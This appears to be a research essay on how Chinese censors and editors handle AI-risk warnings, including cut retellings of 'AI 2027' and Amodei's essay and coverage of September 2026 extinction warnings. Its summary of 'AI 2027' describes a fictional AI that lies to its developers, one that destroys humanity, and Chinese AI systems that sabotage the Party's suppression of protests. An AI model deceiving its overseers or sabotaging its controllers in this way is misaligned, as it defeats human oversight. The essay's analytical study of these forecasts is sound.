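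On this premise, wording matters as well as rank. Shao treats a request for the Party to supervise officials more strictly as a weak challenge, and a demand for free media and elections as a strong one. By analogy, "the regulator should inspect AI companies more often" would probably survive censorship, while "only a free press could expose a dangerous AI project" probably would not. AI policy may also be closer to the top leadership than most policies. *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026) connects it with competition against the United States and with Xi Jinping's goal of making China a "cyber great power". The more closely a policy is connected with Xi, the harder it is to criticise without seeming to criticise him.

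The last candidate is that nobody asked for the criticism, which is the consultation theory.

Shao also objects that three of the original experiment's four collective action events, involving Tibet, Xinjiang and the dissident Ai Weiwei, challenged the Party's rule as well as drawing crowds or threatening to. The fourth, a village revolt over a golf course, was mainly about low-ranking officials. Some of the apparent effect of collective action may therefore come from censors protecting the Party. But censors removed posts that took the government's side on those events as often as posts against it, and someone protecting the Party's image has little reason to delete praise, unless the whole subject is embarrassing.

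### An essay and an invitation

The collective action theory's sharpest prediction concerns two posts that make the same claim. Suppose an engineer publishes an essay arguing that AI companies are building machines that could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control. She later reposts the essay with one added sentence: "Meet outside the company's headquarters in Hangzhou on Saturday at two."

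The theory predicts that censors will leave the essay up, because it isn't tied to an event, and delete the second post, because it gives a place and time for a rally organised by someone outside the government. Her opinion of the government is the same in both. Adding that the rally supported official AI safety policy wouldn't change the prediction, because the theory also predicts deletion of posts about gatherings that support the government.

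Lead pollution is a fairly similar real case. In January 2011 villagers gathered at a battery factory to demand answers about children with lead poisoning, after hospitals reportedly refused to release test results. Posts expressing their anger were among the most heavily censored in King and colleagues' data. News of an environmental agency's new rules on lead, which involved no such gathering, was among the least censored.

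The prediction is less certain while few people have seen the invitation, because King and colleagues studied only events that were already attracting attention. If the rally takes place and people start discussing it, censors who judge the event rather than each post might remove the essay too when people share it to explain the rally. Someone who checked only on Sunday might wrongly conclude that censors had objected to the idea of extinction.

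### A draft rule before and after the deadline

China's rules on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, show what criticism during a comment period can achieve. The CAC published a draft in spring 2023, 132 days after the release of ChatGPT. It made companies responsible for everything their systems produced, including anything false. Chinese experts published critical articles, submitted them to the CAC and recommended a softer approach. The final version appeared 64 days after the comment period closed and exempted research and any system not offered to the public. Brussee calculates that the CAC has revised only one other draft more heavily.

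*Listening and Learning*, from the Wilson Center, describes comment periods as a window in which advocates may legitimately try to influence policy. The consultation theory predicts that advocates lose this protection when the comment period closes. Someone who writes "This rule will not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model" during the comment period is answering the regulator's question, but someone who writes it a month after the rule takes effect is criticising a settled decision. If censors remove the sentence more often after the rule takes effect, that supports the consultation theory. If they remove it equally often in both periods, the collective action theory needs no correction on this point.

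Hu Xijin's silence in 2024 shows how risky it can be to comment on a settled decision. On 22 July Hu, a famous nationalist commentator and former editor of the Global Times, posted on WeChat about a resolution that the Party's Central Committee had just endorsed, and he soon stopped posting. Global Voices' *China's top nationalist influencer Hu Xijin silenced for over a month* (2024) reports that analysts blamed the post, which is no longer online. Hu called for no gathering, so the collective action theory doesn't explain the case. But he is also famous and was writing about a document from the top leadership, so three of the candidate premises fit equally well.

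A comment period does not always protect critics. In July 2024 the government published a draft plan for a national internet ID and invited comments. While the plan was still a draft, Weibo suspended the account of Lao Dongyan, a Tsinghua University law professor who had criticised it, and blocked searches for terms such as "national Internet ID". CHRD and ARTICLE 19's *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) adds that a philosophy professor permanently lost his Weibo account over a critical essay. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* describes deletions of critical comments more generally and calls Lao only the most prominent victim, so the professors' influence might explain their own treatment but not the wider deletions.

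Critics objected to different things in the two drafts. In 2023 they wanted lighter rules so that Chinese AI companies could compete, which the government wanted too. Lao argued that the ID plan was really meant to control what people say online. That comes close to criticising censorship itself, and censors have long removed such criticism. Brussee also finds that public comment does little to change the CAC's rules when the dispute is with the state, as it is over online content.

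Most people who warn of AI danger would want stricter rules, but neither case shows how censors treat calls for them. People who comment that a draft lets companies skip safety tests are blaming the companies, so their comments probably resemble the 2023 criticism. Saying that the state can't be trusted with powerful AI is more like criticizing the ID plan, and censors may remove such comments even during an open comment period.

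### What could make an abstract warning dangerous

Among the changes that could endanger a warning of superintelligence, spreading panic is the one most clearly covered by law. In November 2026 Xinhua published ten police cases about AI-generated rumours. One man had posted a fake video of the glass bridge at Zhangjiajie collapsing, with advice to stay at home, and police took criminal measures against him. Spreading false reports of a danger, epidemic or disaster can bring up to ten days' detention, or up to three years in prison if it seriously disrupts public order and up to seven if the consequences are grave.

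These laws cover false reports of events, so someone who wrote "an AI escaped from a laboratory in Shenzhen tonight" could be punished if it were untrue. "AI may kill us all one day" is a forecast, but a forecast can come close to a rumour if it is precise enough. After an earthquake in Liuzhou in 2026, an official round-up of false information included claims to predict the aftershocks exactly, according to the Beijing News' *利用AI炮制虚假信息 严重误导公众干扰秩序* (2026).

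The campaigns against negative emotions cover more than the law on rumours does, because a post does not have to be false to be targeted. One of the four targets in 2025 was "promoting fear and anxiety", which an essay on human extinction does almost by definition. The New York Times' *Cheer up, or else. China cracks down on the haters and cynics* reports that the notice also condemned "excessively pessimistic sentiment". *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation* (Jiang, 2026) describes another campaign against the malicious incitement of negative sentiment in February 2026. The cases Wang describes concerned jobs and social divisions rather than technology. But a cautious platform could make extinction essays hard to find without any new instruction, so the friction cell is the least certain in the first row.

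An accident inside China would lead readers to connect general warnings about AI with a specific event. On the evening of a fatal AI failure there, someone who posted the invented sentence about not getting a second try would seem to be commenting on the news, even if she had written it months earlier. If victims' families gathered, every post about the accident would be at risk of censorship, according to the collective action theory.

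Naming a Chinese company gives readers a target. Specific names were more common in the WeChat articles that censors removed, and the lead poisoning posts named the battery maker. In May 2026, a list of eight electric-car makers supposedly under investigation circulated, and the industry association quickly denied it. But some accounts had invented the list with AI, so the case shows only that officials object to false claims about companies.

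Fame could matter even for an abstract post. Suppose an essay has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing 1,000 yuan of harm, and deleting it costs the platform 3 yuan in effort and lost traffic. The expected harm is 0.1 yuan, so deletion is not worthwhile. If a celebrity with a hundred times the reach publishes the same essay and the harm grows in proportion, the expected harm is 10 yuan and deletion becomes worthwhile. These figures are invented, and they leave out the extra traffic that a celebrity's post brings the platform.

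A volume burst is probably not enough by itself to get AI warnings deleted, since censors in 2011 deleted no more posts during bursts about policy than at other times. One exception Shao mentions is *Under the Dome*, a documentary about pollution that censors removed after hundreds of millions of people had watched it. An AI warning that reached such an audience might also be removed, even if no one was planning to gather.

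### Results that would count against the predictions

The deletion or survival of a single post is weak evidence, because companies make mistakes and sometimes ignore instructions. The results below are differences in deletion rates between similar posts from similar accounts.

- **Abstract warnings:** the prediction fails if obscure authors lose essays about superintelligence much more often than equally gloomy essays about an asteroid striking the Earth.
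- **Foreign targets:** it fails if censors often remove warnings about American AI companies that call for no action and come at a time without nationalist protests.
- **Jobs and products:** it fails if an individual's complaint reaches as many readers as a cheerful post about AI that people would otherwise find equally interesting, or if censors often delete such complaints when nobody is organising.
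- **Policy criticism:** the collective action theory is incomplete if censors often remove calm criticism when nobody is gathering. If such criticism stays up from famous and obscure authors alike, both inside and outside comment periods, the influence and consultation premises fail.
- **The Party as a danger:** the protection theory fails if these posts survive as often as equally harsh complaints about a policy.
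- **Calls to gather:** the collective action theory fails if widely shared invitations stay up for days, or if censors remove only the ones that criticise the government.

A researcher can't test the fear premise by counting deletions. They would have to ask people what they decided not to post, or compare what people write under their own names with what they write when they believe they are anonymous.

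### Censorship as a signal of state priorities

Some researchers have applied this reasoning to AI. In April 2025 they collected the first Chinese coverage of "AI 2027", a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which the United States and China race to build superintelligence. The forecast's website stayed accessible in China without a VPN, even though one of its scenarios includes a democratic revolution there. The researchers suggested that officials had not blocked it because few people were reading about it, so it had little potential to mobilise anyone.

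They also proposed watching censorship for signs of what the leadership thinks about advanced AI. If officials began consistently blocking foreign forecasts, allowing less variety in domestic discussion and issuing approved messages about China's AI ambitions, the leadership might have come to see the technology as a matter of national security. If the forecasts kept circulating freely, it probably had not. The idea comes from King and colleagues, who wrote in 2014 that the censorship system "leaves large footprints" that reveal the government's intentions.

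The proposal conflicts with the researchers' own explanation for the lack of blocking. If officials tolerate a forecast because it mobilises nobody, they might go on tolerating it after deciding that superintelligence was their highest priority. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it already is. Suppose also that officials would leave the forecast alone 80 per cent of the time if it were a priority and 90 per cent of the time if it were not. The probability after seeing no blocking is

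(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 47%

The observer has learned almost nothing. If officials who cared about superintelligence would leave the forecast uncensored only 10 per cent of the time, seeing it uncensored would lower the probability that they care from 50 to 10 per cent. Censorship is a useful signal of officials' priorities only if it would change substantially when those priorities changed, and the collective action theory gives no reason to expect that for abstract forecasts.

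Silence about a subject can also have causes unrelated to censors. Duff (2026), in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*, thinks that individual writers and editors probably made most of the cuts in Chinese summaries of Western essays, and that readers' greater interest in technology than in geopolitics also affected what the summaries covered. People also commented less on other provinces' affairs after platforms began to display users' locations. Stanford SCCEI's *User Location Disclosure Fails to Deter Overseas Criticism but Amplifies Regional Divisions* attributes this drop to hostile replies from other users rather than to direct repression.

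A deletion also doesn't always reveal leaders' priorities. Yang's *Censoring the Small Stuff* examines how censorship in China has spread beyond obvious political threats, and argues that this makes people see it as normal. A missing post about AI might have been deleted as part of a campaign against gloom, or because a company was nervous. It's also unclear whether a change in priorities would lead to more deletions or fewer, since leaders who had become seriously worried about losing control of AI might want the public to hear more warnings.

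A sudden change in censorship would be more informative than a low or high level. If several competing platforms began removing abstract essays about superintelligence on the same day, with no accident, protest or campaign to explain it, the most likely cause would be an order sent to all of them. The evidence for such an order would be stronger if the platforms also removed essays that praised China's approach to AI. Deletion rates for posts about Ai Weiwei showed a similar sudden rise in the days before his arrest.

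## Content studies: how Chinese media retold Western forecasts of superintelligence

People on the Chinese internet have discussed AI's dangers since at least 2014. In *Online public discourse on artificial intelligence and ethics in China*, Mao and Shi-Kupfer (2021) used search engines to collect posts on AI ethics from WeChat's public accounts and Zhihu up to the end of 2020. After discarding duplicates, event promotions and plain news reports, they had 395 WeChat articles and 372 Zhihu posts.

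Much of this discussion was abstract. On WeChat 45.1 per cent of the articles, and on Zhihu 65.3 per cent of the posts, dealt with general or philosophical questions, such as whether a machine could have morals. About a tenth of the concerns on each platform were that machines would overtake people or make them less human.

WeChat authors who wrote about biased algorithms took most of their examples from abroad, such as Amazon's recruiting software that favoured men. The only Chinese examples were commercial platforms that used algorithms to charge customers different prices. The authors may have been avoiding Chinese targets, but they also relied heavily on American and European research, which is full of local examples. Chinese companies also faced public criticism. In 2018 many people attacked the AI company Megvii online over a video of a system that monitored schoolchildren's faces and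 emotions, and the education ministry later said it would regulate AI in schools.

Two studies have compared Western forecasts of superintelligence with their Chinese retellings. With the original available, researchers can see what a retelling omits, which they can't do with an ordinary post.

### "AI 2027" in its first days

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, uses a story with dates to give their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive. In the story, Chinese spies steal a model from OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, and the Chinese government gathers the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. At the turning point, OpenBrain's researchers discover that their AI has been lying to them, and the company has to decide whether to slow down when China is only a few months behind.

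If OpenBrain keeps racing, AI wipes out humanity with a biological weapon. If it slows down, a small American committee gets AI under control just in time and negotiates a deal with a weaker Chinese superintelligence. The American magazine Cityview (2026) reprints the passage in which pro-democracy protests then spread through China around 2030. China's own AI systems sabotage the Party's attempts to suppress the protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections.

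*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* (2025) covers nine Chinese items about the forecast, mostly from 4 to 7 April 2025.

| Item | Platform | Known audience | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Doomsday timeline" article by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | unknown | timeline has no Chinese elements |
| Question with at least 36 answers | Zhihu | 155,480 views | open argument about the US–China race |
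| Video walkthrough | Bilibili | 105 views | keeps most early scenes, skips the protests |
| Subtitled podcast excerpt | Bilibili | 844 views | stops before the part on China |
| Short retelling | Weibo | unknown | mentions the race briefly |
| Long analysis by Liu Wei | personal blog | unknown | includes theft, rivalry and betrayal by Chinese AI |
| "A science fiction article" | Juejin | 24 views | includes the race, theft and Taiwan |
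| Light-hearted post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | one like, one comment | drops the rivalry, keeps one line on China |
| Short summary | small website | unknown | no mention |

The AI Era article reached the most prominent outlets. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, published it less than a day after the forecast came out. It then appeared on Sina Finance, a financial news site, and The Paper, a state-run news outlet. The article left everything about China out of its timeline but kept the frightening parts. Its headline said superintelligence would take over the world in 2027, and the last entry in the timeline gave humans only a few months to control their own future. The article also reported that Kokotajlo had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 70 per cent, and it ended with experts who thought the forecast was unrealistic.

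The most faithful retelling, on a site for programmers, had 24 views by 18 April. Its author called the forecast science fiction, which may have made it safer to write about theft and Taiwan. Liu Wei also kept most of the plot about China, but called China "East Big", a mild code name. He used a blogging service that is hard to run from inside China, so he may live abroad.

Both Bilibili videos left out sensitive material, but it is unclear why. The presenter of the walkthrough skipped the protests against the Chinese government and the ending in which humanity dies, telling viewers to look that ending up. The other video contained only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast. The researchers inferred an editorial preference from the missing sections, which included those on China and on AI that pursues the wrong goals. However, the uploader may simply have stopped after the first quarter.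 The missing sections also included one of the most harmless, on whether superintelligence could transform science.

The most-read item with a known audience was on Zhihu, where people argued openly about the part of the forecast that AI Era had removed. Many objected that the forecast made China the villain. One user asked why former OpenAI employees should hate China when, by the user's figures, 28 per cent of the company were Chinese immigrants. Others dismissed the forecast as half science fiction or suspected that it was meant to influence American policy.

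The nine items do not reflect nine independent editorial decisions. Several describe the 71-page forecast as a "76-page document", so some writers probably copied from others. If they copied from the AI Era article, a cut made by one editor there would appear in several of the items.

The researchers attributed the censors' failure to block the forecast's website to its small readership. That explanation looks weaker than it did in 2025, because Duff later estimated that Chinese coverage of the forecast had drawn more than a million readers in all, and the site still appeared to be accessible in 2026. But a million is a small audience in China, and many of those readers presumably saw only a summary.

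People who commented on the study offered more mundane reasons. One pointed out that the Great Firewall works from a blacklist, that even popular new sites often go unblocked for months, and that "AI 2027" is too obscure to be an obvious target. Another guessed that the censors had not seen it yet. Blocking the site might not have kept its contents out of China. In a student thesis, Jingyi Chen describes how China's state-owned media keep using material from foreign news outlets that the firewall blocks.

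### Sixty-one sources on four essays

Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, made a similar comparison on a larger scale during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. He collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four Western works that expect superintelligence within a few years:

- "Situational Awareness", in which Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American AI project on the scale of the one that built the atomic bomb;
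- "Superintelligence Strategy", in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence;
- "AI 2027";
- Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic describes the main risks of powerful AI and possible defences.

Duff found 13 articles on the first, six on the second and more than 20 on each of the others. Most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. He estimated that the coverage of Amodei's essay and the coverage of "AI 2027" each had more than a million readers in total.

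Duff classified 85 per cent of the sources, about 52 of the 61, as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content. Even so, most sources did not mention competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four works. The 43 per cent that mentioned it nearly always did so in passing.

The share was 60 per cent for "AI 2027" and 18 per cent for Amodei's essay, or roughly a dozen articles against four. One likely reason is how the two texts are structured. "AI 2027" describes a race, which is hard to retell without a second competitor, whereas Amodei discusses the risks one at a time, so a summary can leave one out without an obvious gap. Another possible reason is that Amodei names the Chinese Communist Party as a threat, which the writers may have found more alarming than a fictional company. The two works were also covered nine months apart, and editors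 may have become more cautious in between.

Some writers changed the wording instead of cutting it. A Chinese headhunting firm translated "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party) as "large state entities". Another summary kept Amodei's worry about people using AI to seize power but omitted that he meant the Chinese government in particular. The coverage was still not hostile to him. AI Era, which summarised his essay the day after he published it, called him "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of American limits on chip exports to China.

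### A translation compared with the original

The longest retelling, Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026), shows most clearly what an editor removed. The Chinese financial news service presents the text as a full translation of Amodei's essay. Duff reports that it omitted only the paragraph singling out the Party, but comparing its English version with the original chapter on the abuse of power reveals more cuts.

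In that chapter, Amodei ranks those who might use AI to seize power "in order of severity". He puts the Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Wallstreetcn kept the phrase but dropped the first entry, so its list opens with democracies. A reader who trusted the translation would conclude that Amodei fears democratic governments most, which reverses his argument.

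The translation also omits an item on AI surveillance that ends with a comparison to the Party's surveillance. Later passages still mention three strategies listed above, though only two remain, and discuss mass surveillance as if it were on the list. The translation leaves out two sentences about TikTok as a channel for Party propaganda. It also drops Amodei's advice not to sell chips to the Party but keeps the argument for blocking them, which is now an argument against a sale that the text has not mentioned.

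The word "totalitarian" never appears in the chapter, although Amodei uses it or "totalitarianism" seven times. Some whole sentences are missing, and elsewhere a milder phrase, such as "centralized abuse", replaces the word. Some of these small changes may have happened when the text was translated back into English.

Surprisingly, the translation still recommends using AI to help defend Taiwan, and says that democracies should use their intelligence services to weaken authoritarian governments from within. It also keeps the suggestion that people may no longer be able to accept dictatorship once AI becomes powerful. That suggestion challenges one-party rule more broadly than the deleted remark about TikTok, so an editor who weighed each argument would hardly have kept it and cut the remark. It looks more as if somebody searched for the Party's name and removed the text around it, by hand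 or with software.

### How the results fit the predictions

All the theories in the previous section's table predicted that abstract warnings would survive censorship, and these did, on accounts with millions of followers and in a state-run outlet. This is some evidence against the idea that a large audience makes censors likely to remove an extinction warning, at least when a technology publication is retelling somebody else's forecast. Censors might respond differently to a celebrity who gave the same warning in the first person.

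The coverage of Amodei's essay also came four months after the CAC began its campaign against excessive pessimism. One Zhihu user, quoted by Duff, compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff. Zhihu threads on the essay had nearly 280,000 views, so the campaign did not hide the subject completely, though recommendation systems may still have limited its reach. To test this, a researcher would have to compare its readership with that of an equally interesting but less pessimistic subject.

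Writers could also report a political demand that came with the warning. In April 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on extinction risk with two Chinese academics, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Several sites published a Chinese commentary that stressed Sanders's proposal for an international treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements. His proposal called for action by governments, not by readers.

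One part of the common guess, about calls to protest, remains almost untested. "AI 2027" predicts an uprising but doesn't urge one, and the Bilibili walkthrough is the only clear case of a Chinese retelling that skipped the protests. AI Era's timeline also lacks them, but it stopped in December 2027, more than two years before they begin. Even from the walkthrough, we can't tell whether the presenter was nervous about crowds or about the Party, because the imagined crowds overthrow the Party.

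Writers most often left out the portrayal of China as an adversary. The rule protecting leaders and the Party best explains this omission for Amodei's essay, which says the Party has the clearest path to an AI-enabled dictatorship. The rule explains less well why so many writers avoided the race itself. China cites competition with the United States as a reason to develop AI, and a story in which China nearly catches up is not obviously insulting. But the race in "AI 2027" also involves theft, and China is behind throughout.

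The rules in the table describe what censors delete, but the two studies found passages that writers or editors removed before publication. Those omissions fit the fear premise, but a writer can leave something out for many other reasons.

### Why writers left China out

Both studies identified self-censorship as the most likely cause. A state order to avoid the subject looks unlikely, because it would probably have produced more consistent coverage. AI Era cut every Chinese element, while Liu Pangpang, writing on Tencent News, kept the line about China waking up to AI in 2026 and joked that it already had. Zhihu users argued about the race for days. An order might still have gone to only a few outlets.

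Editorial rules are harder to dismiss as an explanation. The Wallstreetcn translation is consistent with a publication that forbids describing the Party as a threat but has no rule about Taiwan or dictatorship in general. One careful employee could also have produced the same text. A researcher could check how Wallstreetcn has translated other essays that criticise the Party. If different translators consistently removed the Party's name, the outlet probably has a rule.

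Duff's other explanation is that Chinese readers care more about technology than about geopolitics. "Situational Awareness" gives this some support, because it received a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication, when Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making money. "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mostly about deterrence between states, received the least attention of the four, but its subject is also the most sensitive, so either explanation could account for this.

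The Zhihu thread suggests the opposite, since its users were plainly interested in how the forecast portrayed China, though also annoyed by it. A commenter on *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* thought Chinese readers would see the passages about stolen models as more "China bad" noise and be put off the rest. If so, an editor who wanted people to finish the article would have a commercial reason to cut the same passages as a frightened editor.

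A comparison with Taiwan, where mainland censors have no authority, suggests that some of the omissions would have happened anyway. A column about "AI 2027" in the Taiwanese magazine Business Weekly also leaves out the theft, DeepCent and the Chinese uprising. It mentions China only in a remark about limits on chip exports, and describes the race as one between unnamed governments and companies. The column, which its author posted under the study, is short, so he or she had to leave out most of the plot. This is only one article, but it shows that a researcher can't treat every missing reference to China as evidence that the writer feared censors.

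Lack of space or interest can't explain the Wallstreetcn translation, however, because one more paragraph would make little difference to someone reading an essay of about 19,000 words. Most likely, caution explains the translations that removed the Party's name, while some mixture of caution, taste, lack of space and copying explains the short summaries.

### What a sample of survivors hides

None of the three studies can show how often censors deleted posts about these forecasts, because each sampled only posts that were still online when the researchers searched. In 2011 most deletions came within 24 hours. The 2025 researchers gathered material soon after publication, but they could still have missed a post that disappeared on the first evening. Duff studied works that were up to two years old, so he could have missed posts that had been gone for months. Mao and Shi-Kupfer were looking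 back over six years.

A sample of posts that survive censorship can be very misleading. Suppose people write 1,000 posts about AI danger, and 20 per cent of them call for protest. If censors leave up 20 per cent of those and 90 per cent of the rest, only about 5 per cent of the surviving posts will call for protest.

| | Written | Still online |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for protest | 200 | 40 |
| Other posts | 800 | 720 |
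| Total | 1,000 | 760 |
| Share calling for protest | 20% | about 5% |

A researcher who collects posts after censors have had time to act cannot tell from them how many posts originally called for protest about AI. If 40 of the 760 remaining posts call for protest, censors may have deleted many others that did, or they may have deleted nothing and only about one post in twenty ever called for protest. The remaining posts would look alike in both cases, so collecting more of them would not help. The researcher may therefore conclude that hardly anyone in China wants to protest about AI, even if many people had called for it.

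The same problem affects the finding that 43 per cent of Duff's sources mentioned competition with the United States. If writers had published 100 articles, 60 of which mentioned competition, and censors had deleted 30 of those 60 and none of the others, 30 of the remaining 70 would mention it, which is 43 per cent. Nothing suggests that censors did this, but the published figures can't rule it out. The omissions from the Wallstreetcn translation are more reliable evidence because they don't depend on what happened to any other article.

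### A study that could measure deletion

King and colleagues' method of copying posts before censors delete them would also work for AI warnings. A good time to use it would be when a major foreign essay is published, since Chinese posts about "AI 2027" appeared within a day. The collection software would have to be running already, because news such as the September 2026 resignations from American AI companies comes without warning.

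1. Search Weibo, Zhihu, Bilibili and a fixed list of WeChat public accounts every hour for a broad set of AI terms, and save each new post with its time, view count and number of followers.
2. Revisit every post after an hour, six hours, a day, a week and a month, and record any notice that gives a reason for its disappearance. Authors also delete their own posts, and those should be counted separately.
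3. Have people who don't know which posts disappeared sort them into the five kinds of warning.
4. Compare each group with posts on a matched subject, from similar accounts on the same platform and day. For extinction warnings, equally gloomy posts about asteroids would do.

The matched subject is necessary because platforms delete posts for reasons unrelated to AI. If censors removed 10 per cent of both the AI extinction warnings and the asteroid posts, they would have no special objection to AI. If they removed 15 per cent of the AI warnings but still 10 per cent of the asteroid posts, they might have one, but the researcher would need enough posts to be sure that the difference was not due to chance.

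The usual standard accepts a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists, and asks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. These two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the size of each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

A slightly more exact calculation gives 686, so the study would need about 690 posts per group. Larger differences can be detected with far fewer posts, and about 60 per group would be enough to tell 10 per cent from 30 per cent.

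In practice the researcher would have to collect many more. If only 5 per cent of the posts called for protest, it would take 13,800 posts to find 690 that did. Copies also raise the number needed, because when three sites remove the same article on one instruction, the researcher has observed only one decision. If every article existed in three copies that were always kept or removed together, each group would need about 2,070 posts.

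By this standard, both existing samples are tiny. Someone could still recheck Duff's 61 sources in an afternoon. But even if all of them were online, the true rate of late deletion for such articles could be as high as 5 per cent, and the check would not detect articles that disappeared before he began his study.

Translations offer a cleaner comparison than posts on different subjects. Some Chinese versions of Amodei's essay avoid the Party's name, and others may keep it. If similar accounts published versions that differed mainly in whether they named the Party, and the ones that did disappeared more often, that would be good evidence for a rule protecting the Party. But there may be too few complete translations to test this. The 2025 researchers found only one of "AI 2027", apparently made with Google's Gemini, and it had 105 views.

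Researchers could make up for the shortage by writing the posts themselves and assigning the wording at random, as King and colleagues did in 2013. But under the real-name rules, somebody in China would have to register each account under their own name. A researcher might reasonably ask a volunteer to post two versions of an essay on extinction, but posting an invitation to a protest could put the volunteer in prison. For the fifth kind of warning, researchers will therefore probably have to rely on posts that other people chose to write.

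## Reactions to the extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, within a few days of each other, several people who had built AI for American companies warned that it might kill everyone. So many people discussed the warnings that these weeks can serve as a volume burst for testing the predictions.

### Seven insiders in four days

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on 6 September saying he worried that nobody was ready for machine intelligence to keep rising so quickly. Two days later Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because "neither company is acting responsibly". He wrote that people who develop AI sincerely believe it could kill us all by the end of the decade. His post on X passed 100 million views in less than a day. Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger, who lead safety research at Anthropic,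 backed him publicly, as did Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of their most advanced models. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed.

Mainland outlets reported the extinction claims openly. In *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, Cowhig (2026) translates a Global Times report that Guangming Online, a Party newspaper's website, carried on the morning of 10 September. The report, based on an article by the American news site Axios, said three Anthropic researchers feared that AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade, though they did not consider the threat imminent.

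That afternoon the portal iFeng published a much longer article from the technology publication ifanr, *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026). It quotes seven insiders and links to their posts on X, which the Great Firewall blocks. It also translates each statement, so readers in China could learn what Coxon and the others had written without a VPN. Not all seven predicted extinction. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, for instance, had left Google DeepMind because he feared that a few laboratories were gaining too much power.

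ifanr treated the warnings with some scepticism, citing a paper that argued that talk of extinction can steer public debate towards the interests of a few companies. But it also cited a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, 38 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. The article closes with questions that the public is entitled to ask, such as whether independent evaluators can get the information they need and how dangerous a capability has to be before companies must pause. People need not be experts, ifanr wrote, to demand such arrangements. That comes close to criticism of AI policy, but ifanr blamed no government and did not mention China at all.

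Both articles appeared nine days after rules took effect that forbid creators to spread "speculative information". Forecasts of human extinction are highly speculative, but the platforms evidently did not apply this ban to the articles. However, both outlets were retelling other people's forecasts.

Attention in China was high by then. ifanr's headline describes the resignation as flooding people's feeds, and a report on Amodei's call was second on the list of most-clicked articles beside National Business Daily's *全国网络安全标准化技术委员会发布《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》* (2026). Neither source gives the daily number of posts or the share that censors deleted, so nobody can calculate censorship magnitude from them.

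### The turn after Amodei named China

Unlike the earlier warnings, Amodei's essay treated China as part of the danger. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes his view that a Chinese lead in AI "would pose grave danger". He wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but he also thought a global slowdown would need China's cooperation.

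The Global Times replied the next day with a commentary that Beijing Daily reposted. It called the essay a "Cold War script" under which the United States would hold China back before negotiating a joint slowdown. It objected to Amodei's plan for China, including the chip restrictions, action against distillation (training one model on another's output), and protection of American models from theft. But the commentary accepted that rapid progress in AI had created a real risk of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. Three days earlier, the newspaper had reported the fears of Anthropic's researchers without criticism.

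The commentary also repeated much of Amodei's case against China to attack it. Most of the Chinese sources that Duff collected on Amodei's January essay had not mentioned competition between China and the United States. A state newspaper can apparently print claims that a technology writer would rather leave out, if it also rebuts them.

On 14 September a Reuters reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger American security. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that spreading "threat narratives" and engaging in confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Associated Press translated "spreading threat narratives" as "fearmongering", which makes Guo appear to dismiss talk of extinction. In the headline of Xinhua's report, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (Wu and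 Cao, 2026), "AI threat narratives" could mean stories about dangerous machines or about a dangerous China. The state newspaper Legal Daily took the second meaning in *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), and described the question as one about American companies that call Chinese AI a threat.

Guo's answer the following day supports that reading, since it suggests he did not see the extinction warnings as mere scaremongering. When a Bloomberg reporter asked him to elaborate, he said that the faster AI advanced, the more promptly measures against loss of control had to improve. According to the text published by Guancha, a nationalist news site, he also cited a new official framework on AI safety and said that a few countries or companies could not solve the problem alone.

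The headlines show the same division. They are translated and slightly shortened here.

| Date | Source | Headline | Where the danger lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September | Global Times, in Cowhig | US researcher's "doomsday warning": uncontrolled AI could destroy humanity | AI |
| 10 September | ifanr | Anthropic researcher resigns, seven AI insiders warn in four days: could AI wipe out humanity? | AI |
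| 13 September | Global Times, in Beijing Daily | Taking aim at Chinese AI! America's "tech right" serves up a Cold War script | American technology leaders |
| 14 September | National Business Daily | Anthropic calls for slower AI progress, and Altman and Musk respond | not stated |
| 14 September | Wu and Cao | Foreign Ministry: spreading AI threat narratives is in nobody's interest | people who spread such narratives |

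National Business Daily ran a neutral headline the day after the Global Times commentary. If propaganda officials ordered outlets to attack Amodei, some outlets either did not receive the order or were not bound by it.

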